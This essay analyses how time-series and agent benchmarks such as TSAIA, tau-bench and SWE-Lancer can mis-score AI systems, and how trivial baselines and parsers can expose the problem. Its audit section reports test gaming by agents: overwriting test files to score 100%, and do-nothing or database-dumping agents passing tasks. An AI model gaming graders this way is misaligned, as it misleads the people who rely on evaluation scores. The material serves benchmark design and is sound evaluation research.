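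Llama 3.1's average annualized return was 0.05 rather than zero, so at least one strategy probably made a trade. The averages also don't show whether a strategy never traded or traded only very small amounts. Ye and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 as competitive on these tasks. Its success rate supports that description, but its returns show no sign of trading skill.

The same condition can fail a good strategy. A strategy that limits the loss to 2% when a stock falls 20% fails, while buying and holding a stock that happens to rise 15% would pass.

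Rejecting answers without trades would not solve the problem, because staying in cash is the right decision when prices are about to fall. The difference between a profitable strategy and always holding cash appears only over many questions. A strategy that gains 10% in six periods and loses 3% in four has a success rate of 60% and an average return of 4.8%, while always holding cash has a success rate of 100% and an average return of zero.

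### Stock volatility and fixed error limits

TS-Reasoner passed 98% of questions about a stock's future volatility, which measures how much its price moves. Its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) on them averaged 0.62, or 62%. If the true volatility is 20%, an error of that size means a forecast of 7.6% or 32.4%, which few investors would call a success.

TS-Reasoner still did better than every other system in the comparison on both pass rate and average MAPE. GPT-4o writing free code, for example, passed 28% of the questions with an average MAPE of 0.84. TS-Reasoner had no solved example of this question type, so the result is fair evidence that it could put together a working program for a new task, but much weaker evidence that its forecasts were good. A forecast of zero volatility would have a MAPE of 1.00, and the average error of TS-Reasoner's passing forecasts was 38% lower.

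A MAPE limit of 1 is also looser for forecasts that are too low than for those that are too high. For a single value, any positive forecast below twice the true value passes, so a units mistake can pass or fail depending on its direction. Suppose a stock's daily volatility is 1.26%, which is equivalent to 20% a year. A program that returns the daily figure when the question asks for the annual one has an error of 0.94 and passes, while one that makes the reverse mistake has an error of about 15 and fails.

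The right limit also depends on how predictable the quantity is. TS-Reasoner's average MAPE for load ranged from 6% to 15% across groups of questions. Most TSAIA models forecast share prices with an average error of 5% or 6%. A limit of 1, or 100%, would accept a forecast of $1 for a share that trades at $100.

The limit for financial measures has a related weakness, because an absolute error of 0.05 can be large or small. If an investment's maximum drawdown was 4%, an answer of zero is off by 0.04 and passes. The Sharpe ratio divides an investment's return above a risk-free rate by its volatility, so a return of 32%, a volatility of 20% and a risk-free rate of 2% give a ratio of 1.5. But an analyst who assumes a risk-free rate of zero gets 1.6 and fails, although both conventions are common.

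Seven of the eight models tested in TSAIA passed at least 82% of the questions about annualized volatility. On the Sharpe ratio, two models passed 73% and the others 18% to 36%. Ye and colleagues suggest that models do better on measures with simple or familiar formulas. The fixed tolerance of 0.05 may also contribute to the gap, since it is a quarter of a typical volatility of 0.20 but only 3% of a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. It can't fully explain the gap, because maximum drawdowns are also small numbers and no model passed more than 45% of the questions about them.

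### Outcome validity and task validity

Better-known benchmarks have had similar problems. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of tools. The checklist separates two properties that a score needs before it can measure an ability:

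- **Outcome validity:** a positive result from the grader truly indicates that the agent completed the task.
- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

A zero forecast that passes is a failure of outcome validity, because the user asked for an accurate forecast and didn't get one. Copying the four-line weather program from the prompt is a problem of task validity, because a planner may get the labels right this way without being able to compose an analysis.

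Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to audit ten benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported results.

One of the ten was tau-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader checks the database and, for some tasks, looks for certain text in the reply.

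An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that printed the entire database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because its output contained whatever text the grader checked for.

The paper's introduction presents the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, but the detailed audit gives tau-bench full marks for task validity and deducts points for outcome validity. The audit's label seems better, because the grader credited the agent with doing the job even though it never answered the customer.

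Two programming benchmarks also gave credit for missing or incorrect work. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors, loose tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Grading errors can also make scores too low. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. After some live websites changed their layout, 13 of its 46 browser tasks no longer worked, which lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 points.

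The checklist also asks developers to publish the results of trivial agents. By the auditors' count, only one of the ten benchmarks did so. That was GAIA, a test of general assistants, which reported the score of a plain search engine. TSAIA's results include a chance level for the multiple-choice questions but no trivial answers for the other tasks, such as an array of zeros or a strategy that never trades, though these would have taken little time to test.

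### When declining is the right answer

The do-nothing agent scored well on tau-bench because refusing was the correct response to some tasks. Benchmark designers have good reasons to include such tasks, since a tool that invents an answer to an impossible question can do harm. By contrast, none of TSAIA's success conditions rewards a refusal, and its prompt includes the instruction to "leave no unanswered questions behind".

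*GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) tests environmental map analysis and includes impossible questions, which the agent should decline. The agent is given 93 questions about Spain and Portugal and 16 tools, including one that compares two areas and one for rejecting a task. Some of the impossible questions ask about municipalities that don't exist or indicators that the system doesn't have. Others ask for statistics from map layers that the system can display but not analyze.

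An agent that always declined would pass some or all of the impossible questions. It would fail the solvable ones, because each specifies the tool calls the agent should make and the text its answer must contain. For example, one question asks whether Murcia or Córdoba is more suitable for storing carbon dioxide. The expected answer gives both figures, 68.5% and 68.4%, and notes that the difference is within the tolerance.

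An agent that always declined to answer would score at most the share of impossible questions, which Diaz-Ireland and colleagues do not report. The best of their nine models, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 60.8% of the questions, and the weakest, Gemma 3 27B, passed 15.8%. To beat Gemma, the agent would need at least 15 of the 93 questions to be impossible. Publishing the agent's score would show how much of each model's result could come from refusals.

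Requiring specific text and tool calls also makes it harder for a model to pass by staying silent, since the grader can check for an explicit refusal. But strict matching rejects some sound answers. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues found that failed answers often used the right tool but lacked a keyword, or had the keywords but made one unnecessary tool call.

Pairing questions would offer more protection. A designer could ask for the erosion risk in a real municipality and in an invented one, and give credit only if the agent answers the first question and declines the second. An agent that always declines would then score zero, as would one that always produces a number.

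### Setting a minimum from a trivial answer's score

A benchmark designer can replace fixed limits, such as a MAPE of 1, with limits based on what trivial answers score. The designer would first write a few trivial answers for each type of task and run them through the evaluator. For load forecasts, these could be all zeros, the last recorded load repeated, and a flat line at the limit stated in the question. For anomaly labels, they could be all 0s and all 1s.

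The designer then takes the trivial answer that does best on average for that type of task and requires a real answer to close part of the gap between it and a perfect score. With a trivial score *t* and a required share *m* of the gap, the limits are:

maximum MAPE = (1 − *m*) × *t*

minimum F1 score = *t* + *m* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose *m* is 0.2. If repeating the last load has a MAPE of 0.12, a forecast passes with a MAPE of 0.096 or less. In the weather series with 11 anomalous hours out of 219, labeling every hour anomalous gets an F1 score of 0.096, so the minimum passing score is 0.096 + 0.2 × 0.904 = 0.28. For stock volatility, if repeating the previous period's value had a MAPE of 0.70, the limit would be 0.56, and a forecast with TS-Reasoner's average error of 0.62 would fail.

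The value of *m* is a judgment, but a designer can state it once and use it for both kinds of score. Trading has no perfect score to measure against, so the designer could instead require the average return over many periods, including those with losses, to beat both holding cash and holding the stock.

Random answers need more care because their scores vary. In the causal question with five links among 12 pairs, a random choice of five pairs gets at least three links right 31% of the time and at least four right 4.5% of the time, so requiring four correct links would exclude about 95% of random answers. With only three variables and two links among six pairs, a random choice of two pairs is completely right one time in 15. Even requiring a perfect score would then exclude only about 93% of random answers, so such questions are informative only in groups.

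A measured minimum can be too strict when the trivial answer is already very good. If the load is almost constant for an hour, repeating the last value might have a MAPE of 0.002, and a forecast with a MAPE of 0.003 would fail despite being accurate enough for a grid operator. The evaluator could also accept any forecast with an error the user considers acceptable, such as a MAPE of up to 0.01. The repeated value would then pass too, so the designer should leave such questions out when comparing how well systems analyze data.

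## Output format and its effect on the score

The evaluator can judge the quality of an answer only if it can read the answer. A score of 0 can mean that the program crashed, that its answer had the wrong shape or type, or that the analysis was wrong, and the success rate does not separate these cases.

### Crashes, wrong shapes and wrong answers

Ye and colleagues print several failures from the TS-Reasoner experiments, all with a status of 0:

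| Failure | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Find the causal links among four business variables | The program used `n_variables` without defining it |
| Crash | Forecast load for 17 minutes | The program multiplied a Python list by a decimal |
| Wrong shape | Forecast load for 68 minutes | The program returned 67 values |
| Broken constraint | Forecast wind power within a variability limit | The forecast varied by more than 0.0305 megawatts |
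| Poor analysis | Find extreme weather in 279 hours | The labels had an F1 score of 0 |

The examples come from both TS-Reasoner and its competitors, without labels to show which system made which mistake.

The forecast with 67 values may have been good. Its printed values, such as 0.87 and 0.89 megawatts, meet the required minimum of 0.70. The missing value could come from a common Python slip, since `range(1, 68)` stops before 68 and produces only 67 numbers. But the evaluator can't grade the 67 values as they are, because the output doesn't show which minute is missing. If it is the last, the values line up with the true loads, but if it is the first, the evaluator would compare every value with the load one minute too early. With a load that rises 1% a minute, that would give an otherwise perfect forecast a MAPE of about 0.01.

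Multiplying a list as if it were a numerical array can either crash the program or produce an answer of the wrong length. Multiplying a list of 17 loads by 1.05 stops the program, but multiplying it by 2 repeats the list, and the program continues with 34 values. If the loads were in a numerical array, both operations would scale each value as intended.

A program that runs and one that fails can also share the same analysis. On one TSAIA causal question, DeepSeek's reasoning model ranked pairs of variables by how strongly one correlated with the next value of the other, then kept the top four. Ye and colleagues show that its first draft lacked a closing parenthesis and its second used a library without importing it. The third ran and led to a passing answer. All three drafts used the same method, so grading the first would have recorded a failure for an analysis that passed once the code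 ran.

### What fixed interfaces contribute

The error breakdown for load forecasting without companion data shows how much crashes can matter. It includes a ReAct agent, which uses GPT-4o to alternate between written reasoning and actions. Ye and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts out of 80 questions:

| System | Passed | Execution errors | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
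| TS-Reasoner | 74 (92.5%) | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| ReAct agent | 47 (58.8%) | 27 (33.8%) | 6 (7.5%) |

TS-Reasoner and the ReAct agent had the same number of failures other than execution errors, so execution errors account for the whole gap in their success rates. Of the 53 ReAct answers without an execution error, 47 passed, or 89%. That rate may overstate the agent's analytical ability, since its programs may have crashed on the harder questions. If none of the 27 programs with execution errors contained a passing analysis, the agent's analytical success rate was 58.8%. If all of them did, it was 92.5%, the same as TS-Reasoner's.

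The agent's passing forecasts were also less accurate, with an average MAPE of 0.287 against 0.103 for TS-Reasoner. The breakdown therefore shows that the difference in success rates is poor evidence of how much better TS-Reasoner's analysis was, but not that the two systems analyzed data equally well.

The breakdown also doesn't show how many of the 27 programs crashed, because the paper counts invalid outputs as execution failures. TSAIA's error categories similarly combine output that fails to run with output that fails to parse. Gemini 2.0 and Codestral had many execution errors on nearly all TSAIA task types, and Ye and colleagues conclude that these models have limited suitability for multi-step time series reasoning. That may be true, but a model that did the analysis and returned it in a form that couldn't be parsed would have the same errors.

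TS-Reasoner's operators prevent many of these errors. The planner gives the forecasting operator, UniPreOP, a history, a number of future steps and the name of a model. The operator returns an array with one row per future step, so a request for 68 minutes produces 68 rows however accurate the forecast is. The conversion operator turns anomaly scores into 0s and 1s, so the planner never has to build that array itself.

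Suppose an operator repeats the last recorded load and gets a MAPE of 0.12, while a free-code model fits a forecaster with a MAPE of 0.04 but drops one value. The more accurate forecast fails because it is one value short, and the operator's answer passes. A fairer test of analysis would give the free-code model a small helper function that checks the length and type of its output before submission.

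The ReAct agent also received no error messages to help it repair its programs. But TS-Reasoner passed 90.0% of questions even with all feedback switched off, so its tested operators probably explain much of its reliability. Ye and colleagues say the results underscore the need for domain-specialized agents, but a general coding agent might gain much of the same reliability from a library of tested functions.

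### When format is part of the job

For a company choosing a system to install, the success rate that counts format failures as failures is more relevant than the one that excludes them. A power company whose scheduling software needs 68 values can't use an output with 67, or a program that crashes.

This argument is strongest for requirements that the user needs. The length of the forecast and the use of 0s and 1s are in the question, and other software may depend on them. TSAIA also requires the model to put its code between special tags, store the answer in a variable called `predictions` and avoid Markdown code fences. Those rules exist for the benchmark's own software. A model that stores a correct forecast under the name `forecast` has broken an instruction, but an engineer reading the notebook would still have the correct forecast.

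Format failures also have different consequences from bad analysis. If a program crashes or returns 67 values instead of 68, the company knows at once and can run it again. If the program returns 68 plausible but wrong values, the company may schedule its generators by them. Even a buyer who cares only about finished work should therefore want the two kinds of failure counted separately.

### Finding the answer in a written response

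Even with multiple-choice questions, the evaluator has to find the chosen option in the model's response. *TimeSeriesExam* (Cai, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 700 multiple-choice questions on basic concepts such as trends, noise and anomalies. The models receive each series as a plot or as text.

Ye and colleagues scored TS-Reasoner on this exam using "strict accuracy", which compares only the final answer in a response with the correct option. They say that the original metric checked the complete response, and that Cai and colleagues, who created the exam, agreed that the strict version better reflects a model's ability. The paper by Cai and colleagues does not state how the original metric matched answers. If it searched the whole response for the correct option, it could give credit for an option that the model mentioned but did not choose.

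Searching a whole response for the correct option could give credit to a wrong answer. In one example from the exam paper, GPT-4o was asked for the main cyclic pattern in a series. It described the plot, repeated all four options and then correctly chose the sine wave. A search would have found "SineWave" even if GPT-4o had chosen the square wave.

The effect on a score depends on how often a model repeats the options. If it does so in a share *r* of its responses and chooses correctly with probability *a*, regardless of whether it repeats them, then:

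whole-response score = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

Suppose one model chooses correctly 60% of the time and repeats the options in half of its responses. Whole-response matching counts every response that repeats the options as correct, so the model scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. A second model that gives only a letter and is right 75% of the time scores 75% by either method. The first model scores 5 points higher than the second under whole-response matching but 15 points lower under strict accuracy. Under whole-response matching, it scores higher whenever it repeats the options in more than 37.5% of its responses.

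Strict accuracy can err the other way, by giving a model too little credit. Cai and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and in one example GPT-4o copies out the entire series before analyzing it. A response that reaches the limit before stating a choice gets no credit, even if its reasoning has already determined the answer.

A model can also give an option's letter with the wrong text. In an example from Gwiazda and colleagues, two models quote option A as a linear trend with a sine wave and a third quotes it as an exponential trend with a sine wave, so at least one must have misquoted it. All three answers were wrong, but on another question a grader that checks the letter could mark such an answer differently from one that checks the text.

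For some models, the extraction rule makes no difference. In *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026) graded their time series model on a 746-question version of the exam. An exact match on the final line and a more flexible method gave the same result for every response. They had trained the model to answer multiple-choice questions with the option's label and text, so this result is weak evidence about general models that explain their answers in many different ways.

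One paper's model came first with 78.55%, ahead of a system with a published score of 78.0%. The difference is about four questions, so the order could change if the evaluators behind the two scores treated five ambiguous responses differently.

Very low scores can indicate extraction problems. Chen and colleagues measured 14.7% for a model called TimeOmni-VL and attribute the low score to the model's probable failure to transfer to the exam. Random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options, and more on questions with fewer. If the model was only guessing among four options, about 41% of its responses must have had no recognizable answer, since 0.59 × 25% ≈ 14.7%. A consistent preference for wrong options could produce the same score, so someone would have to read the responses to determine the cause.

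Published scores for the same model also vary. In the final round of Cai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy on plots was about 85%, weighted by the number of questions in each category. Gwiazda and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, later reported 73%. Differences in answer extraction, prompts, plot resolution and the exact questions may all have contributed.

### The same tools in a different notation

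Two studies from 2026 changed the notation while keeping the tasks the same. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) compared JSON with two more compact formats on four tool-use benchmarks, using five configurations of open-weight models. TOON replaces much of JSON's punctuation with indentation and table-like rows. TRON defines a repeated structure once and then lists only its values.

In one condition, the models read tool descriptions and results in the new format but still wrote their calls in JSON. The table shows their accuracy on about 2,000 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

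| Model | JSON | TOON | TRON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 93.3% | 63.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93.0% | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 88.8% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.5% | 81.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 82.7% | 51.1% | 42.3% |

The model that scores highest with JSON ranks third with TOON and fourth with TRON. Mistral's score drops 36 points with TOON but only 6 with TRON. When the models also have to write their calls in the new formats, accuracy on tasks that require several calls at once falls to nearly zero for most combinations.

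Reading the new formats had a smaller effect when averaged over the four benchmarks. Scores fell by 1 to 9 points with TOON, while the change with TRON ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. Kutschka and Geiger describe TRON as a drop-in replacement for JSON when a task offers many similar tools. More caution is warranted given the BFCL results, where three of the five configurations lost 27 to 44 points. Yet on another benchmark, Mistral gained 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON, so no fixed correction could convert a score from one notation to another.

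*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with short Python scripts. It tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 BFCL tasks. The functions just returned their arguments, so the scores measure only whether the models wrote the right calls.

On average, the models scored 78.6% with JSON and 77.0% with Python. Eleven of the 14 did at least as well with Python, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. Among the other three, GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%.

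Patel and colleagues trace these losses to one formatting error. In multi-line scripts, the three models wrote a backslash and the letter n where Python needed an actual line break. Python stopped with a syntax error, and the task scored zero. Without these models, the averages are 78.0% for JSON and 82.3% for Python, so this error reverses the overall comparison.

Patel and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's error as a gap in capability, because the prompt asked for real line breaks and the smaller GPT-5-nano used them. But GPT-4o can write working multi-line programs. It passed all of TSAIA's maximum-load questions without companion data by writing free-form Python. In Patel and colleagues' setup, the models had to put the script inside a quoted shell command, which may have been harder than writing the script itself.

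Notation can also affect what a system can do. On tasks that required many separate calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call in JSON when the task needed up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With a Python script, it was still perfect at 100 calls. A more forgiving grader couldn't fix the JSON failures, because the model never made the missing calls.

### Grading with a strict and a tolerant parser

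A parser is the part of an evaluator that extracts the answer from a model's output. Benchmark designers can separate format errors from analysis errors by grading the same saved outputs twice, once with a strict parser and once with a tolerant one. The strict parser accepts only the format in the instructions. The tolerant parser first applies a published list of repairs, the same for every system. The evaluator then applies the same constraints and quality limits to the answers from both parsers.

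In trial runs by Kutschka and Geiger, two reasoning models put their reasoning before the answer, and Llama 4 Scout wrapped its answers in Markdown formatting. With the original parser, either format would have reduced a model's scores to zero across whole sets of tests. The researchers changed the parser to remove the extra text, and they recommend that benchmarks publish such details alongside their main scores.

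A repair can change how an answer is packaged, but it should never add content or use the true answer:

| Output | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|
| Code inside Markdown marks | Remove the marks and run the code |
| A 68-by-1 table where the question asks for a flat list | Flatten it and grade it |
| True and False for anomaly labels | Convert them to 1 and 0 |
| The answer under the wrong variable name | Accept it if no other output could be the answer |
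| 67 values where the question asks for 68 | Record a format failure |
| Two different options as the final choice | Record a format failure |

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, with these results:

| Result | Operator system | Free-code system |
|---|---|---|
| Passes as delivered | 90 | 62 |
| Passes only after repair | 1 | 20 |
| Readable, but fails on constraints or quality | 8 | 10 |
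| Crashed or still unreadable | 1 | 8 |

The strict success rates are 90% and 62%, a gap of 28 points. The tolerant rates are 91% and 82%, a gap of 9 points, so most of the strict gap comes from output format. The last row gives the most questions each system could have passed if its crashed and unreadable answers had been gradable, which is 90 for the free-code system and 92 for the operator system.

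Designers should read a sample of the answers on which the parsers disagree, because a tolerant parser can be too generous, for example by searching the whole response and crediting any mention of the correct option. They should also count how often the grader fails. On one of Kutschka and Geiger's benchmarks, a language model judged some of the answers, and its verdict was not valid JSON in about 3.6% of the trials they checked. This lowered the scores of the models it was judging.

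Separate figures for formatting and correctness can also show how much of a model's improvement comes from better formatting. When Gwiazda and colleagues trained a small model on heart questions, its accuracy on heart recordings rose by 25 points. Their figures imply that the share of properly formatted answers rose from 63% to 95%, and that this alone accounts for roughly 11 of those points.

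## Average quality and comparison with simple baselines

Forecasts with 5% and 60% errors can count equally toward the success rate, so benchmarks also report how good the answers were. TSAIA and the TS-Reasoner experiments both average quality over only the answers that passed. A failed question lowers a system's success rate but doesn't affect its average error, so a system that fails the hard questions can look more accurate than one that solves them.

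### How hard questions drop out of the average

One set of questions in the TS-Reasoner experiments supplies companion data and limits how much the load may vary. The success rates that Ye and colleagues report fit 18 questions:

| System | Passed | Average MAPE of passing forecasts | Average if each failure counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing free code | 9 of 18 | 0.0443 | 0.52 |
| TS-Reasoner | 17 of 18 | 0.0577 | 0.11 |

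The last column puts the failures back into the average:

GPT-4o: (9 × 0.0443 + 9 × 1) / 18 = 0.52

TS-Reasoner: (17 × 0.0577 + 1 × 1) / 18 = 0.11

GPT-4o has the lower published error, but its nine passing forecasts may have been for the easier questions. If TS-Reasoner had an average error of 0.030 on those nine questions and 0.089 on the other eight it passed, its overall average would still be about 0.058, even though it beat GPT-4o on the questions they both solved. The published figures are consistent with this case, but also with one in which GPT-4o was better on the shared questions.

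TSAIA has a more extreme example. These are four of the eight models on its 17 questions of the same kind, from the lowest published error to the highest:

| Model | Passed | Average MAPE of passing forecasts | Average if each failure counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 6 of 17 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1 of 17 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 16 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
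| Qwen-Max | 13 of 17 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Gemini 2.0's average comes from a single forecast, which is why Ye and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.00 for it.

The overall averages in Ye and colleagues' TS-Reasoner paper are also distorted, because they give the four types of limit equal weight regardless of how many forecasts passed under each. With companion data, GPT-4o passed 19 questions with a maximum load and 9 with a variability limit, but each group gets a quarter of the weight in its overall error of 0.082. Weighting every passing forecast equally would give 0.088.

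The paper incorrectly gives the average error for OpenAI's o1 without companion data as 0.127. The four errors range from 0.143 to 0.167, and their average is 0.152.

### What a failure should cost

If a system passes a share *s* of the questions with an average error *q*, and each failure counts as an error *P*, then:

average with failures = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *P*

Setting *P* to 1 matches the evaluator's limit and treats a failed answer as no better than a forecast of zero at every step. But it gives the same penalty to very different failures, such as a crash and a forecast that is 5% off and only just exceeds the permitted variation.

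The choice of *P* matters less when one system passes far more questions. On the 18 variability questions, TS-Reasoner scores better than GPT-4o for any *P* above 0.073, so GPT-4o would be the better choice only if a failed answer did less harm than a forecast that is 7.3% off.

A benchmark designer could also set *P* to the error of the user's fallback method. If a power company would otherwise repeat the last recorded load, with a MAPE of 0.12, the averages would be 0.082 for GPT-4o and 0.061 for TS-Reasoner. This assumes that the company notices the failure, but it could not tell that a forecast had a MAPE of 1.3 until the true loads came in.

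Anomaly labels require less judgment, because an array of all 0s already has an F1 score of 0. On TSAIA's extreme weather questions with anomaly-free readings, Gemini 2.0 had the highest average F1 score on the questions it passed, 0.96, but it passed 14% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.90 and passed 62%. If failures count as 0, Gemini's average falls to 0.13 and Claude's to 0.56.

Another method compares two systems only on the questions that both solved. It needs no penalty and controls for difficulty, but it requires results for each question. It also discards the questions that only one system solved, which may be the best evidence of a difference. GPT-4o and TS-Reasoner must share at least eight solved questions out of the 18 on variability. A comparison of all eight TSAIA models would cover at most one question, because Gemini passed only one.

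For anomaly detection and causal discovery, Ye and colleagues plot success rate on the horizontal axis and the average quality of passing answers on the vertical axis. They prefer systems toward the upper right, and they note that some competitors have better quality scores on a small subset of questions. The plot sets no penalty for failures, so readers can apply their own. But it can't rank two systems when one is higher and the other is farther right, and the average quality still excludes failures. A system with no successes has no average quality, and an early version of the paper omits such systems from the plot.

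### ARIMA and other ready-made forecasters

An average error of 0.10 may be good for one load series and poor for another. Running a simple method on the same questions shows how hard they are. Ye and colleagues include several such baselines, among them ARIMA, a statistical method used since the 1970s that predicts each value from recent values and recent prediction errors.

The table gives results on the 80 questions without companion data. ChatTime is a model that handles both time series and text. AutoGluon is a software package that automatically fits and combines several forecasting models.

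| System | Passed | Average MAPE of passing forecasts | Average if each failure counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Reasoner without retrieval | 79 | 0.150 | 0.161 |
| ARIMA | 77 | 0.152 | 0.183 |
| TS-Reasoner | 74 | 0.103 | 0.171 |
| Chronos | 68 | 0.186 | 0.308 |
| ChatTime | 64 | 0.111 | 0.289 |
| GPT-4o writing free code | 59 | 0.222 | 0.417 |
| AutoGluon | 48 | 0.158 | 0.495 |

ARIMA passed three more questions than TS-Reasoner, but its forecast error was about 50% higher. With a penalty of 1 for each failure, the two systems score nearly the same. TS-Reasoner stays ahead for any penalty below 1.34.

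ARIMA also did better than every language model that wrote its own code. Several of these models could have called ARIMA, because the free-code agents had statsmodels, a Python library that includes it. Their failures are therefore little evidence of whether the forecasting problem was hard. TS-Reasoner's planner could also have matched the baseline's forecasts with one call, since its forecasting operator includes ARIMA.

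ARIMA cannot take a question in English as input, so someone had to pick out the series and the number of steps to forecast, and the comparison leaves out this work. An engineer could do it once for a company that makes the same forecast every morning, and the baseline would then be a real alternative. But if a company's staff ask new questions every day, a system that accepts questions in English has value that the comparison doesn't measure.

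ARIMA loses its advantage on the other forecasting questions. On questions that cover several grids at once, it passed 55 of 80 with an average MAPE of 0.419, while TS-Reasoner passed 76 with an average of 0.154. On questions with companion data, ARIMA passed 80% with an average MAPE of 0.214, compared with 98.6% and 0.062 for TS-Reasoner. ARIMA may have been tested on a different set of companion-data questions. The other systems' results are consistent with 18 questions, but ARIMA's 85% success rate for limits on step-to-step change is impossible with 18 (15 passes would be 83% and 16 would be 89%). All four of ARIMA's success rates are consistent with 20 questions.

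On questions that cover several grids, AutoGluon is closer to TS-Reasoner than its overall record suggests. For maximum load, AutoGluon's average MAPE was 0.094 and TS-Reasoner's was 0.149, and AutoGluon passed 17 of 20 questions to TS-Reasoner's 18. If each failure counts as a MAPE of 1, AutoGluon is slightly ahead, at 0.230 against 0.234. It also had lower errors for minimum load and step-to-step change, but it failed enough of those questions to finish well behind TS-Reasoner.

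### What happens without the retrieval operators

TS-Reasoner's accuracy advantage over ARIMA seems to come from the weather data that its retrieval operators fetch. Without those operators, its average MAPE rises by 46%, to 0.150, close to ARIMA's 0.152. The planner's program also requests temperatures for the forecast period. Because the test loads are historical, an archive can supply the weather that actually occurred. A company forecasting tomorrow's load would have only a weather forecast, so its gain from retrieval would probably be smaller.

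The results for each type of limit show where passes and failures changed. Each entry gives the number of passes out of 20 and the average MAPE of the passing forecasts.

| Limit | Full TS-Reasoner | Without the custom-code operator | Without the retrieval operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum load | 20 (0.080) | 17 (0.056) | 20 (0.135) |
| Minimum load | 20 (0.137) | 16 (0.156) | 20 (0.172) |
| Step-to-step change | 17 (0.119) | 3 (0.119) | 19 (0.171) |
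| Variability | 17 (0.077) | 16 (0.084) | 20 (0.123) |

All five questions that the system gained without retrieval had a limit on how much the load could change. ARIMA did well on the same two types, with 18 and 20 passes, probably because both ARIMA and the system without retrieval produce smoother forecasts. ARIMA's predictions often settle toward a steady level after a few steps, and a forecast that ignores the weather has fewer inputs that could make it rise and fall. A smooth forecast can stay within these limits even if nothing in the program enforces them, so a system can score a higher success rate by missing real changes in the load.

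Whether retrieval improves the system depends on the penalty for a failure. The full system has the better average for any penalty below 0.84, and the version without retrieval is better above that. If breaking a limit could damage equipment, a company might reasonably prefer smoother but less accurate forecasts.

The custom-code column shows the effect of dropping failures from the average. For maximum load, the average error appears to improve from 0.080 to 0.056 when the operator is missing, but three more questions failed. Counting each of those failures as an error of 1 raises the average to 0.197.

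### Chance level for causal discovery

An even simpler baseline for causal discovery is to place the links at random. According to the question in the example with five business variables, 40% of the 20 ordered pairs have a relationship, so the true grid has 8 links. The program also marks 8 links, 5 of them correctly, so it misses 3 true links and adds 3 false ones. Its accuracy of 0.76 counts all 25 cells, including the five on the diagonal that pair a variable with itself.

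A program that placed 8 links at random among the 20 pairs would get an average of 8 × 8/20 = 3.2 right. It would miss 4.8 links and add 4.8 false ones, so 9.6 of the 25 cells would be wrong and its average accuracy would be (25 − 9.6)/25 = 0.62. About 11% of random grids would do at least as well as the program in the example.

For *n* variables, *N* = *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs and *k* links, the chance level is:

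average accuracy = 1 − 2*k*(1 − *k*/*N*)/*n*²

The F1 score on the links ignores the cells where both grids have a 0, including the diagonal. The example program's precision and recall are both 5/8, so its F1 score is 0.625. Placing links at random would give an average F1 score of 3.2/8 = 0.40. An empty grid would have an F1 score of 0, although its accuracy of 0.68 is higher than that of random placement.

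F1 has a chance level of its own, which equals the share of pairs that have a link. These are the levels for four questions that Ye and colleagues print:

| Variables | Links | Chance accuracy, all cells | Chance accuracy, without the diagonal | Chance F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 12 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 4 of 20 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 8 of 20 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 21 of 30 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

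An F1 score of 0.65 would be excellent for the second question and worse than guessing for the last. An evaluator can make the questions comparable by measuring how far each score gets from chance to perfect:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the example with 8 links, this gives (0.76 − 0.616)/(1 − 0.616) = 0.375. Adjusting the F1 score gives the same result, (0.625 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.375. After the adjustment, the two scores always agree when the program marks the stated number of links, so the choice between them matters much less.

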